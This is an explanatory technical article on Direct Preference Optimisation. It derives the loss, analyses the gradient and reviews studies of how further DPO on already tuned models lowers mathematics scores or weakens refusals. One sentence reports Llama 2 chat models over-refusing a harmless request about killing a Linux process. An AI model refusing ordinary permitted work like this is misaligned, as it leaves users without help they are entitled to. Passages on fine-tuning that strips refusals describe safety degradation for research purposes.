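# Direct Preference Optimisation and why it can degrade models that are already tuned

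## Preference training and the models it starts from

Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO) is a method for training a language model on comparisons between answers. Each training example has a prompt and two answers, one marked as better, and training makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique used to train the first ChatGPT. "Vanilla" DPO means the method as first published, without the many later modifications.

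Developers often apply DPO to a model that has already had training of this kind. In some studies, DPO then lowered the model's mathematics scores, its rate of refusing harmful requests or its steerability, while in others it did no harm. Researchers have offered several explanations for the damage but disagree about which matters most.

### The probability of an answer

A language model works on tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To produce an answer, a program draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the step until the model produces an end marker. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product with one factor for each of its $T$ tokens:

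$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and $\pi$ for "policy", the word that reinforcement learning uses for whatever chooses the actions.

The probability a model gives an answer is the product of the probabilities it gives each token, so it is tiny for an answer of several hundred tokens. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports an average answer length of 284 tokens in the human preference data for Meta's Llama 3 models. If a model gives each token in an answer of that length a probability of 0.8, which is fairly confident, the whole answer has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻²⁸. Researchers work with logarithms instead, which turn the product into a sum, and the same answer has a log-probability of about −63. An answer twice as long and just as predictable would have a log-probability of about −127, so a low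 value doesn't by itself mean that an answer is bad.

The informative quantity is the difference between two log-probabilities, such as those of the same answer before and after training. Small changes at each token add up over a long answer. If training raises the probability of each token from 0.80 to 0.81, the log-probability of the 284-token answer rises by about 3.5, which makes the answer 34 times as likely. The probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt sum to one, so when one answer becomes less likely, others become more likely, and these may be answers that don't appear in the training data.

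### Imitation and comparison

Pre-training, the first and longest stage, teaches a model to predict the next token across a large collection of text. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example in which a base model asked for the capital of France may ask for the capitals of Germany and Italy instead of answering.

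Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), also called instruction tuning, fixes this by imitation. The developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to reproduce the answers, minimising $-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ averaged over the examples. Every example raises the probability of its answer, so SFT cannot mark an answer as one to avoid. It also depends on a person or a stronger model having written an answer worth copying.

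Comparisons avoid both limits. Rafailov and colleagues note that people's judgements of which answer is better are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "winner" and "loser"). For Llama 3, annotators compared answers from two different models and graded the strength of their preference on four levels. Meta trained only on pairs from the top two levels. Many newer datasets use a strong language model instead of a person to judge the answers.

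Turning such verdicts into a training signal requires some assumption about how choices arise. Nearly all work in the field uses the Bradley–Terry model, which supposes that each answer has a hidden score, or reward, $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

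Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to win. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance of winning, a gap of 3 gives it 95%, and no finite gap gives it 100%. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons between answers to the same prompt can determine the difference in their scores but not the scores themselves.

### Reinforcement learning with a leash

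RLHF puts these pieces together in three phases. The developer first fine-tunes a base model with SFT. Next comes a reward model, usually a copy of the SFT model with an added layer that outputs a single number. The developer fits it to the preference pairs by minimising

$$-\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big),$$

which is the Bradley–Terry formula read as a prediction of who wins. In the last phase the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, classically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The objective has two terms:

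$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The first is the average reward of the model's current answers. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from the start of this phase. The KL divergence measures this distance by averaging, over answers from the model in training, the log of the ratio between each answer's probability under that model and its probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It is zero when the two models agree, and it grows when the trained model puts a lot of probability on answers that are unlikely under the reference model.

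A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point by penalising changes more heavily. With β at 0.1, a rise of 3.5 in an answer's log-probability adds a penalty of 0.35, so the answer's reward must be 0.35 higher to offset it.

Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only for answers like those it was trained on, and a language model that strays far from them can get high scores for poor text. Without a penalty, the language model may also collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. Lambert reproduces a 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic that shows the first problem. Bai's team split a preference dataset in half, trained a separate reward model on each half and then optimised a language model against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model no longer carried over to the other. This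 stage, in which the objective still improves while the answers get worse, is called over-optimisation.

DPO starts from the same objective but trains the language model directly on a fixed set of preference pairs, without using a reward model or generating new answers.

### Whose answers are in the pairs

In RLHF, the model is scored on answers it generates during training. DPO trains on stored pairs of answers, which can come from any source. Pairs are on-policy if the answers were sampled from the model about to be trained, and off-policy if people or other models wrote them. Lambert points out that reinforcement learning researchers use "on-policy" more strictly, for data from the model exactly as it is at the current step. In work on DPO, the term usually covers anything sampled from the starting checkpoint, even though the model drifts away from that checkpoint during training.

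The original recipe was on-policy in this looser sense, since it sampled two answers from the reference model, had people label them, and then trained on the result. Rafailov and colleagues added that practitioners would rather reuse public datasets, and later recipes range from mostly on-policy to fully off-policy. Meta trained Llama 3 mainly on the latest batches of pairs, collected with the best models from earlier rounds, so that the data stayed close to the model in training. Tülu 3, a fully documented recipe from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), also from 2024, mixed the model's own answers with those of other models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the report on Ai2's next family of open models, describes a fully off-policy recipe for the reasoning models, in which the chosen answers came from Alibaba's Qwen3 32B and the rejected ones from the far weaker Qwen3 0.6B.

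### What a released model has been through

Companies that publish model weights commonly offer a base version and an "Instruct" version, which can already have had extensive further training. Llama 3 Instruct went through six rounds of post-training (everything that follows pre-training). Each round used new preference annotations and new SFT data, partly sampled from the latest models, and Meta averaged the weights of several runs at each stage. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the 7B Instruct model of the Olmo 3 family was trained on about 2.2 million SFT examples, after an earlier SFT run on reasoning traces, then on about 260,000 preference pairs with DPO, and then by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this last method, an automatic check replaces the reward model where an answer can be shown to be right or wrong.

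The order of the training stages also varies. Apertus 1.5 8B, one of the models that *Represented but misread* (2026) examines, went through reinforcement learning before DPO and another alignment stage after it. Several of the 2026 recipes that Lambert describes train a set of specialist models (nine for Kimi K3) and then distil them into one final model.

In the later sections, an already tuned model is one that has been through instruction tuning, and usually preference or reinforcement training too, before the DPO run. These are usually released Instruct models, many of which were already trained with DPO. When someone runs DPO again, the reference model is the released model, which includes the effects of all that earlier training.

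People have good reasons to run preference training again on a model that has already had it. Some want to make the model's safety behaviour stricter or looser. Llama 2's chat models, for example, became notorious in 2023 for refusing to explain how to "kill" a Linux process because of the verb. Others want a different tone, competence in a specialist field, or training on newer preference data. Starting from an Instruct model saves them from rebuilding a pipeline that few outside the large laboratories could afford. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) observed that Meta and OpenAI were encouraging such customisation. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) samples the resulting models on public hubs, where third parties offer derivatives for coding, function calling and cybersecurity, and some made solely to remove refusals. Their makers used SFT, DPO and reinforcement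 learning, among other methods, and an organisation that adopts such a model may never repeat the original safety training. Lambert is more cautious about starting from tuned models, writing that they can be much harder to change and that for a trait such as over-refusal it is often best to start from the base model.

### Why a second run has more to lose

A base model has little chat quality to damage. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024), the base Llama-2-7B won only 2.4% of comparisons against its own instruction-tuned version. A first tuning run does weaken some abilities, an effect the literature calls an alignment tax. In *Improving Instruct Models for Free*, İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that scaling back the effect of instruction tuning made models better at picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt, but somewhat worse at following instructions.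 Still, a first run improves the model a great deal. A later run starts from a model that already answers well, refuses what its developer wanted it to refuse and solves problems it learned to solve through reinforcement learning. The new dataset usually covers only a small part of this. If it contains no arithmetic and no harmful requests, the loss can fall steadily while the model gets worse at arithmetic and at refusing harmful requests.

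Weaker refusals are the best-documented harm from further fine-tuning. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* reported that training on benign datasets weakened refusals, though less than training on harmful examples did. In *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), attacks on Llama 2 and Mistral models succeeded more often after fine-tuning on school mathematics, film-review sentiment or code. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists possible reasons, including that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of an answer and resides in a small share of the weights. This evidence concerns fine-tuning in general, mostly SFT, and does not show that DPO has the same effect.

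A model can also lose capabilities when the new answers are worse than those it has already learned from. Ettinger and colleagues continued SFT on a 7B checkpoint that had already finished SFT, using answers from Qwen3 32B. Its scores fell on all ten benchmarks, and the average dropped from 70.3 to 64.5. DPO on the same answers, each paired with a much weaker one, raised the average to 72.9. The effect also depends on the starting model. In *Towards Better Understanding Table Instruction Tuning* (2025), training on table tasks lowered scores on IFEval, a test of precise instruction following, by more than 20 points for models built on Mistral but raised them for models built on Phi.

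In many such cases, the further a model moves from its starting point, the more it forgets. Lambert reports experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) in which forgetting of old tasks closely followed the KL divergence between the trained and original models (R² = 0.96), even though they measured the divergence only on prompts from the new task. Distance from the starting model is therefore a useful warning sign in any further training run, whatever the method.

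### The tests that recur

Four measurements come up again and again in studies of DPO on tuned models:

- GSM8K is a set of school-level mathematics word problems, scored by whether the final answer is right.
- AlpacaEval 2 measures chat quality: a judge model compares the answers with those of a fixed rival, and the score is the share of wins, usually with a correction for the judge's liking for length.
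- MMLU is a large multiple-choice test of knowledge across many subjects.
- Refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. On harmless requests the same count measures over-refusal, and there a lower figure is better.

Judged chat scores and benchmark scores can move independently. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, cites a case in which training on selected conversations improved judged chat scores but barely changed MMLU. GSM8K scores need particular care because they depend on how the question is posed. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, asked models to reason step by step without worked examples, and the base models beat their tuned versions, by as much as 32.67% for Llama 3 70B. When the prompt included worked examples, the tuned versions matched or beat the base models. A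 lower GSM8K score after a DPO run may therefore mean that the model has become worse at arithmetic, or only that it now responds differently to one style of prompt. Testing with a single prompt format is not enough to tell which.

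## How DPO turns a preference pair into a loss

For any given reward function, a formula gives the best possible model under the RLHF objective without any training. Earlier work had derived this formula, and Rafailov and colleagues rearranged it to express the reward in terms of the model. This turns the loss for training a reward model into a loss for training the language model.

### The best model for a given reward

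Take one prompt $x$ and a fixed reward $r(x,y)$. The KL divergence is an average over the model's own answers, as the reward term is, so both fit inside a single average:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(y\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Dividing by −β turns the maximum into a minimum. Since $r/\beta$ equals $\log e^{r/\beta}$, the reward can then move inside the logarithm:

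$$\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(y\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator is the reference model's probability for the answer, multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. Over all answers these products don't sum to one, so they are not yet a probability distribution. Dividing each of them by their total makes them one. The total is the partition function, $Z(x)$:

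$$Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad \pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In terms of $\pi^*$, the quantity to minimise is

$$\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\big]-\log Z(x).$$

The second term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The first term is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical (Gibbs' inequality). The best model is therefore $\pi^*$.

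Suppose, for example, that a prompt has three possible answers, with reference probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% and rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.2. With β = 0.1, the factors are 1, 2.7 and 7.4, and the best model assigns the answers probabilities of 28%, 38% and 34%. With β = 1, the factors are all close to 1, so the probabilities barely change from the reference, to 57%, 31% and 12%.

At β = 0.1, modest preferences produce large changes. A reward gap of 1, which corresponds to a 73% preference, multiplies the odds between the two answers by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. In answers of several hundred tokens, this difference of 10 in log-probability averages only a few hundredths per token.

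The formula is hard to use directly because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{1420}$ possible answers of 284 tokens. RLHF avoids computing the sum by using reinforcement learning to approach $\pi^*$ step by step.

### Solving for the reward

DPO avoids the sum in another way. Taking the logarithm of the formula for $\pi^*$ and rearranging it gives the reward:

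$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The partition function is still there, but it depends only on the prompt and is the same for every answer to it. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. In that difference the two $\beta\log Z(x)$ terms cancel:

$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho^{*}(y_w)-\beta\log\rho^{*}(y_l)\big),\qquad \rho^{*}(y)=\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

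Everything on the right is now a probability that a language model can compute for a given answer. The unknown $\pi^*$ remains, and DPO replaces it with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, and adjusts the weights until the formula predicts the recorded preferences as well as possible. The loss is the negative log of the predicted probability, averaged over the dataset:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

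This is the reward-model loss from RLHF with one substitution. In place of a separate network's score stands the implicit reward,

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

which is positive for an answer that has become more likely since the start of training and negative for one that has become less likely. The expression inside σ, the chosen answer's implicit reward minus the rejected answer's, is the reward margin.

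Rafailov and colleagues prove that the substitution doesn't rule out any preferences. Rewards that differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt predict the same choices and have the same best model. Each set of such rewards contains exactly one with the form of an implicit reward, provided the reference model gives every answer some probability.

The loss takes a few lines of code. For each pair, the program needs four log-probabilities, one for each answer under each of the two models. The reference model never changes, so its two log-probabilities can be computed in a single pass over the dataset before training. According to Lambert, this halves peak memory use.

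### Where the equivalence is exact

The proof that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum assumes a model that can represent every possible distribution over answers. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) examines real networks, which have a finite number of weights and so can express only some implicit rewards. If the true reward is among them, DPO finds the RLHF optimum. Otherwise it finds an approximation, which the paper describes as unreliable.

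RLHF has a similar weakness in its reward model, so neither method is always better. In controlled experiments, *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) compared RLHF with online DPO, which trains on freshly sampled answers. RLHF did better when the reward model could represent the true reward but the language model could not represent the best policy. Online DPO did better in the reverse case.

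The DPO loss has no KL penalty term. It contains only log-ratios for the two stored answers in each pair, so it doesn't measure how the model's other answers have changed. β still restrains the model, because it sets how far the log-probabilities must move to reach a given margin. At β = 0.1, a margin of 1.5 requires the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities to widen by 15, while at β = 0.5 a widening of 3 is enough.

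### The gradient and its weight

Training adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, which the gradient gives. Write $u$ for the reward margin of one pair. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(u)$ with respect to $u$ is $-\sigma(-u)$. The reference model is frozen, so only the trained model's log-probabilities contribute to the derivative of $u$. Together these give:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\underbrace{\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)}_{\text{weight}}\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

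The bracket at the end has two terms, one that makes the chosen answer more likely and one that makes the rejected answer less likely. The first term alone would be supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answer. The weight in front, which is between 0 and 1, scales both terms equally. It is the probability, according to the implicit rewards, that the rejected answer would win the comparison, so it is large when the rejected answer has the higher implicit reward and small when the chosen answer does.

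| Reward margin | Widening of the log-probability gap at β = 0.1 | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | −15 | 1.70 | 0.82 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 15 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 30 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 50 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Without this weight, training can break down. Rafailov and colleagues also tried unlikelihood training, an older, unweighted method that raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. On Reddit summarisation prompts, the resulting model repeated the word "when" over and over. They attribute this to the unconstrained push against rejected answers. A log-probability has no lower limit, so the push never weakens. In DPO the push weakens as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so the loss has no finite optimum.

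In vanilla DPO, the weight does not reflect whether the annotator found the chosen answer slightly better or far better, because each pair records only which answer won. Lambert lists this among the method's weaknesses, and several later variants add information about preference strength.

### Two outcomes with the same loss

Suppose β is 0.1 and, before training, the model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −40 and the rejected answer −42. Training could change these values in many ways, two of which appear below.

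| | Start | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, chosen | −40 | −38 | −45 |
| Log-probability, rejected | −42 | −55 | −62 |
| Implicit reward, chosen | 0 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| Implicit reward, rejected | 0 | −1.3 | −2.0 |
| Reward margin | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Loss | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Weight | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The chosen answer has become about 7 times as likely as before in outcome A and about 150 times less likely in outcome B. The loss is the same because the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities widened by 15 both times. In A, the chosen answer's log-probability rose by 2 and the rejected answer's fell by 13, while in B they fell by 5 and 20 respectively.

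These outcomes look the same in a training log that shows only the loss or the margin. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) explains that DPO optimises the relative margin and does not directly constrain the likelihood of either answer or where the lost probability goes.

Outcome B is common in practice. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, took Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, fine-tuned it on GPT-4o's solutions to programming problems and then ran DPO. GPT-4o's correct solutions were the chosen answers, and incorrect programs from various models were the rejected ones. The team then measured log-probabilities on a fixed set of 512 prompts:

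| Source of the rejected answers | Change, chosen | Change, rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The fine-tuned 14B model itself | −6.8 | −16.3 |
| The original 14B Instruct model | −8.2 | −44.4 |
| A 3B model | −10.2 | −63.5 |

The chosen answers lost probability on average in all three runs. In each of the six sources the team tested, at most 12.5% of prompts had a chosen answer that kept its probability and a rejected answer that lost some. The usual explanation is that similar answers lose probability together.

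### The first step on an already tuned model

A DPO run normally begins with two copies of the same model. Every log-ratio is then log 1, which is 0, so every pair has a margin of 0, a loss of log 2 (0.693) and a weight of 0.5. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) interprets log 2 as the loss of a coin flip, the value for two answers of equal quality.

An already tuned model may be nothing like a coin flip on these pairs. Suppose it gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −40 and the rejected answer −90, which makes the chosen one $e^{50}$ times as likely. The pair still starts with a weight of 0.5. So does a pair with the two values swapped, which the model ranks badly wrong. The reason is clearer if one rearranges the margin:

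$$u=\beta\Big[\big(\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)-\big(\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The margin is the change in the gap since the run began, so any gap the model had beforehand does not count towards it. When a reward model is trained for RLHF, by contrast, a pair whose chosen answer already scores 5 points higher has a weight of 0.007 and almost no further influence.

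Cai and colleagues write out the first step for a whole dataset. It moves the weights along

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\text{average of }\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\;-\;\text{average of }\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\Big).$$

These averages include pairs that show behaviour the tuned model already has in the same way as pairs that correct a real fault. If nine-tenths of the dataset is pairs of the first kind, they supply nine-tenths of the terms in the first update.

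The source of the rejected answers also affects the first training step. The gradient of the log-probability averages to exactly zero over a model's own random samples, because raising the probability of some answers must lower that of others. If the rejected answers were an unfiltered sample from the model, they would contribute nothing on average, and the first step would be a scaled-down step of SFT on the chosen answers. Real rejected answers are filtered, but the measurements are consistent with a weaker effect when the model wrote them itself. For the 14B model, Cai and colleagues found an average rejected-answer gradient of size 1.56 when the fine-tuned model had written the answers, and between 2.1 and 3.1 when other models had.

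The pairs' weights become more unequal as training goes on. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, added up each pair's weight over training. On GPT-2 models with 1,000 pairs, the top tenth of pairs held about 11% of the total at first, close to an equal share, and 40–44% after 1,000 passes over the data. In instruction-tuned models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, the total became concentrated on a small subset of pairs within three passes. By their formula, the gradient vanishes for a pair only if the model gained its preference for the chosen response during the run, although Sasaki and Sato describe it as vanishing for easy pairs where the model already prefers that response.

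Repeated runs therefore keep widening the gap between the answers. In outcome A, the gap has grown from 2 to 17 and the pair's weight has dropped to 0.18. If a developer starts a second DPO run from that model and the new data includes the same pair, the weight returns to 0.5. To bring the loss down to 0.20 again, the second run has to widen the gap by another 15, to 32, even though the model ranked the pair correctly before the first run.

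A low loss may not be enough to correct the order of a pair that the model ranks wrongly. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that the loss needed to correct a pair depends on how wrong the reference model was. If the rejected answer starts 20 ahead in log-probability, then at β = 0.1 the order flips only at a margin of 2, where the loss is 0.13. At a loss of 0.20, the rejected answer is still 5 ahead.

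Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that this limits the equivalence between the two methods, which they say fails whenever the reference model favours the rejected answer by more than the reward gap divided by β. But the algebra above holds without that condition. With a reward gap of 1 and β = 0.1, the RLHF optimum shifts the log-probability gap by 10 towards the preferred answer. If the reference model favours the rejected answer by 20, RLHF therefore still favours it by 10, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Their result is better read as a warning that the optimum shared by both methods can rank answers wrongly when the reference model is poor.

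### What the original experiments tested

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. Their default settings were a β of 0.1, batches of 64 pairs and a learning rate that rose to 10⁻⁶ over the first 150 steps. They tuned β only a little.

The first task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The team fine-tuned GPT-2-large on IMDb reviews, sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, and used an existing sentiment classifier to pick the better one in each of the six possible pairs. Since the classifier defined the true reward, they could measure exactly how much reward each method gained for a given KL divergence. In 22 runs across the competing methods, DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of divergence. It also beat a version of PPO that trained on the classifier's own scores instead of a learned reward model.

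The second task was to summarise Reddit posts. Training started from a 6-billion-parameter GPT-J model already fine-tuned on human-written summaries, with β set to 0.5. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's 57% of the time, with each method at its best sampling temperature. When human judges compared the two methods' summaries with each other, they preferred DPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which the training data did not include, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the human-written summaries and PPO won 26%.

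The third task was single-turn dialogue, with Anthropic's dataset of 170,000 conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. No suitable SFT model existed, so the team first fine-tuned the base model Pythia-2.8B on the chosen answers. DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose answers beat the chosen answers in the test set. It did about as well as sampling 128 answers and keeping the one a reward model scored highest. The comparison with PPO is weakest on this task, because the team could not get a publicly available PPO model to outperform the base model and used best-of-128 as a rough stand-in.

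Lambert reports that several later comparisons put reinforcement learning slightly ahead of DPO. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) isolated one possible reason by using the DPO loss in both cases and changing only the data. Training on fresh samples from the model beat training on a fixed dataset, even after careful tuning had raised the fixed-dataset scores well above those in earlier work. Lambert concludes in *Lecture 6* that DPO leads to a good model but not the best one.

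The original experiments started from models that had been through SFT on the task at hand but had no earlier preference training, so none were already tuned in the sense used here. The evaluations covered only that task or a closely related one. The team did not test whether the models had become worse at mathematics, at general knowledge or at refusing harmful requests, so the results don't show whether such damage occurred.

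In the dialogue experiment, DPO's win rate peaked fairly early and then declined slightly as training continued. Rafailov and colleagues asked in their discussion whether this was over-optimisation, but left the question open. A year later, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO does over-optimise, in some settings after only a quarter of the first pass through the data.

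## What happens when tuned models are trained further with DPO

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, tested DPO more widely than the original experiments had. They ran it on two released Instruct models and two freshly fine-tuned ones, then measured chat quality, knowledge, common sense, truthfulness and mathematics. Chat scores rose in all four models, but mathematics scores fell sharply in one Instruct model and hardly at all in the other.

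### Design of the comparison

SimPO is an alternative to DPO that drops the reference model and uses an answer's average log-probability per token as its reward. Meng and colleagues compared it with DPO and seven other methods on four starting models. They made two by fine-tuning the base versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on UltraChat-200k, a public set of conversations. The other two were Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which their developers had already tuned. The team could not tell how much preference training these two had already had.

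The preference pairs also differed. For the freshly fine-tuned models, the team used UltraFeedback, a public dataset of prompts with graded answers from many models. For the Instruct models, it kept the prompts but had each model write five new answers per prompt. A separate ranking model, PairRM, then picked the best as the chosen answer and the worst as the rejected one. The pairs were therefore on-policy for the Instruct models and off-policy for the freshly fine-tuned ones.

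In every run, Meng and colleagues made one pass through the data in batches of 128. They tried four learning rates for each method, from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶. For DPO they also tried β values of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, giving at most 12 combinations. SimPO has an extra setting and had up to 48 combinations. They reported the best result for each method. Their main measure was performance on chat benchmarks, so the selected settings probably favour chat over mathematics.

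The table gives each model's scores before and after DPO. Arena-Hard is a second judged chat test of 500 difficult technical requests. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions. ARC tests school science, and HellaSwag and Winograd test common sense.

| | Mistral, fresh SFT | Mistral Instruct | Llama 3, fresh SFT | Llama 3 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 8.4 → 15.1 | 17.1 → 26.8 | 6.2 → 18.2 | 26.0 → 40.3 |
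| Arena-Hard | 1.3 → 10.4 | 12.6 → 16.3 | 3.3 → 15.9 | 22.3 → 32.6 |
| GSM8K | 28.13 → 21.76 | 40.49 → 40.33 | 46.32 → 38.67 | 68.69 → 49.81 |
| MMLU | 60.10 → 58.48 | 60.40 → 60.53 | 64.88 → 64.31 | 67.06 → 66.88 |
| TruthfulQA | 40.35 → 53.06 | 66.81 → 66.71 | 45.33 → 53.48 | 51.66 → 59.01 |
| ARC | 58.28 → 61.26 | 63.57 → 65.36 | 60.15 → 64.42 | 61.01 → 63.99 |
| HellaSwag | 80.76 → 83.59 | 84.79 → 85.86 | 81.37 → 83.87 | 78.57 → 80.78 |
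| Winograd | 76.40 → 76.80 | 76.64 → 76.80 | 75.77 → 76.32 | 74.35 → 74.66 |
| Average of the last six | 57.34 → 59.16 | 65.45 → 65.93 | 62.30 → 63.51 | 66.89 → 65.86 |

Most of these changes are small or favourable. TruthfulQA scores rose by 7 to 13 points in three of the models, and Meng and colleagues tentatively attribute this to training examples that reward truthfulness. MMLU scores changed by less than 2 points in every case.

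The exception is GSM8K, where Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 249 fewer of the 1,319 test problems after DPO. Its average over the six benchmarks fell by only one point because gains on other benchmarks offset most of the loss, so a developer who checked only the average could easily have missed the drop on GSM8K.

### Better labels and a different prompt

One possible cause was poor labelling. PairRM might have picked the wrong answers as best and worst, particularly on mathematical prompts. In July 2024 the team repeated the Llama-3-8B-Instruct runs with a stronger reward model, ArmoRM, as the judge of the model's own answers. The results for all nine methods were:

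| Method | AlpacaEval 2, first labels | AlpacaEval 2, new labels | GSM8K, first labels | GSM8K, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.0 | 26.0 | 68.69 | 68.69 |
| SimPO | 44.7 | 53.7 | 50.72 | 55.65 |
| DPO | 40.3 | 48.2 | 49.81 | 54.51 |
| R-DPO | 41.1 | 48.0 | 43.90 | 52.99 |
| IPO | 35.6 | 46.8 | 58.23 | 56.33 |
| ORPO | 28.5 | 38.1 | 64.59 | 66.72 |
| RRHF | 31.3 | 37.9 | 66.11 | 58.68 |
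| KTO | 33.1 | 34.1 | 57.01 | 66.41 |
| CPO | 28.9 | 34.1 | 67.40 | 67.78 |
| SLiC-HF | 26.9 | 33.9 | 66.57 | 68.23 |

With the new labels, DPO lowered the GSM8K score by 14.2 points instead of 18.9, and the chat score rose further. MMLU ended slightly above its starting value, at 67.33. Poor labels may therefore explain part of the damage, but most of the GSM8K drop remained.

The methods that raised the chat score most also tended to lower the mathematics score most. With the new labels, the four methods with the highest AlpacaEval scores have the four lowest GSM8K scores. Meng and colleagues observed that methods with an SFT term in the loss (RRHF, SLiC-HF, CPO and ORPO) preserved mathematical ability, although RRHF lost 10 points with the new labels. When they added such a term to SimPO, GSM8K rose from 55.65 to 64.06, but AlpacaEval 2 fell from 53.7 to 41.4. Some methods may preserve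 mathematical ability only because they change the model less.

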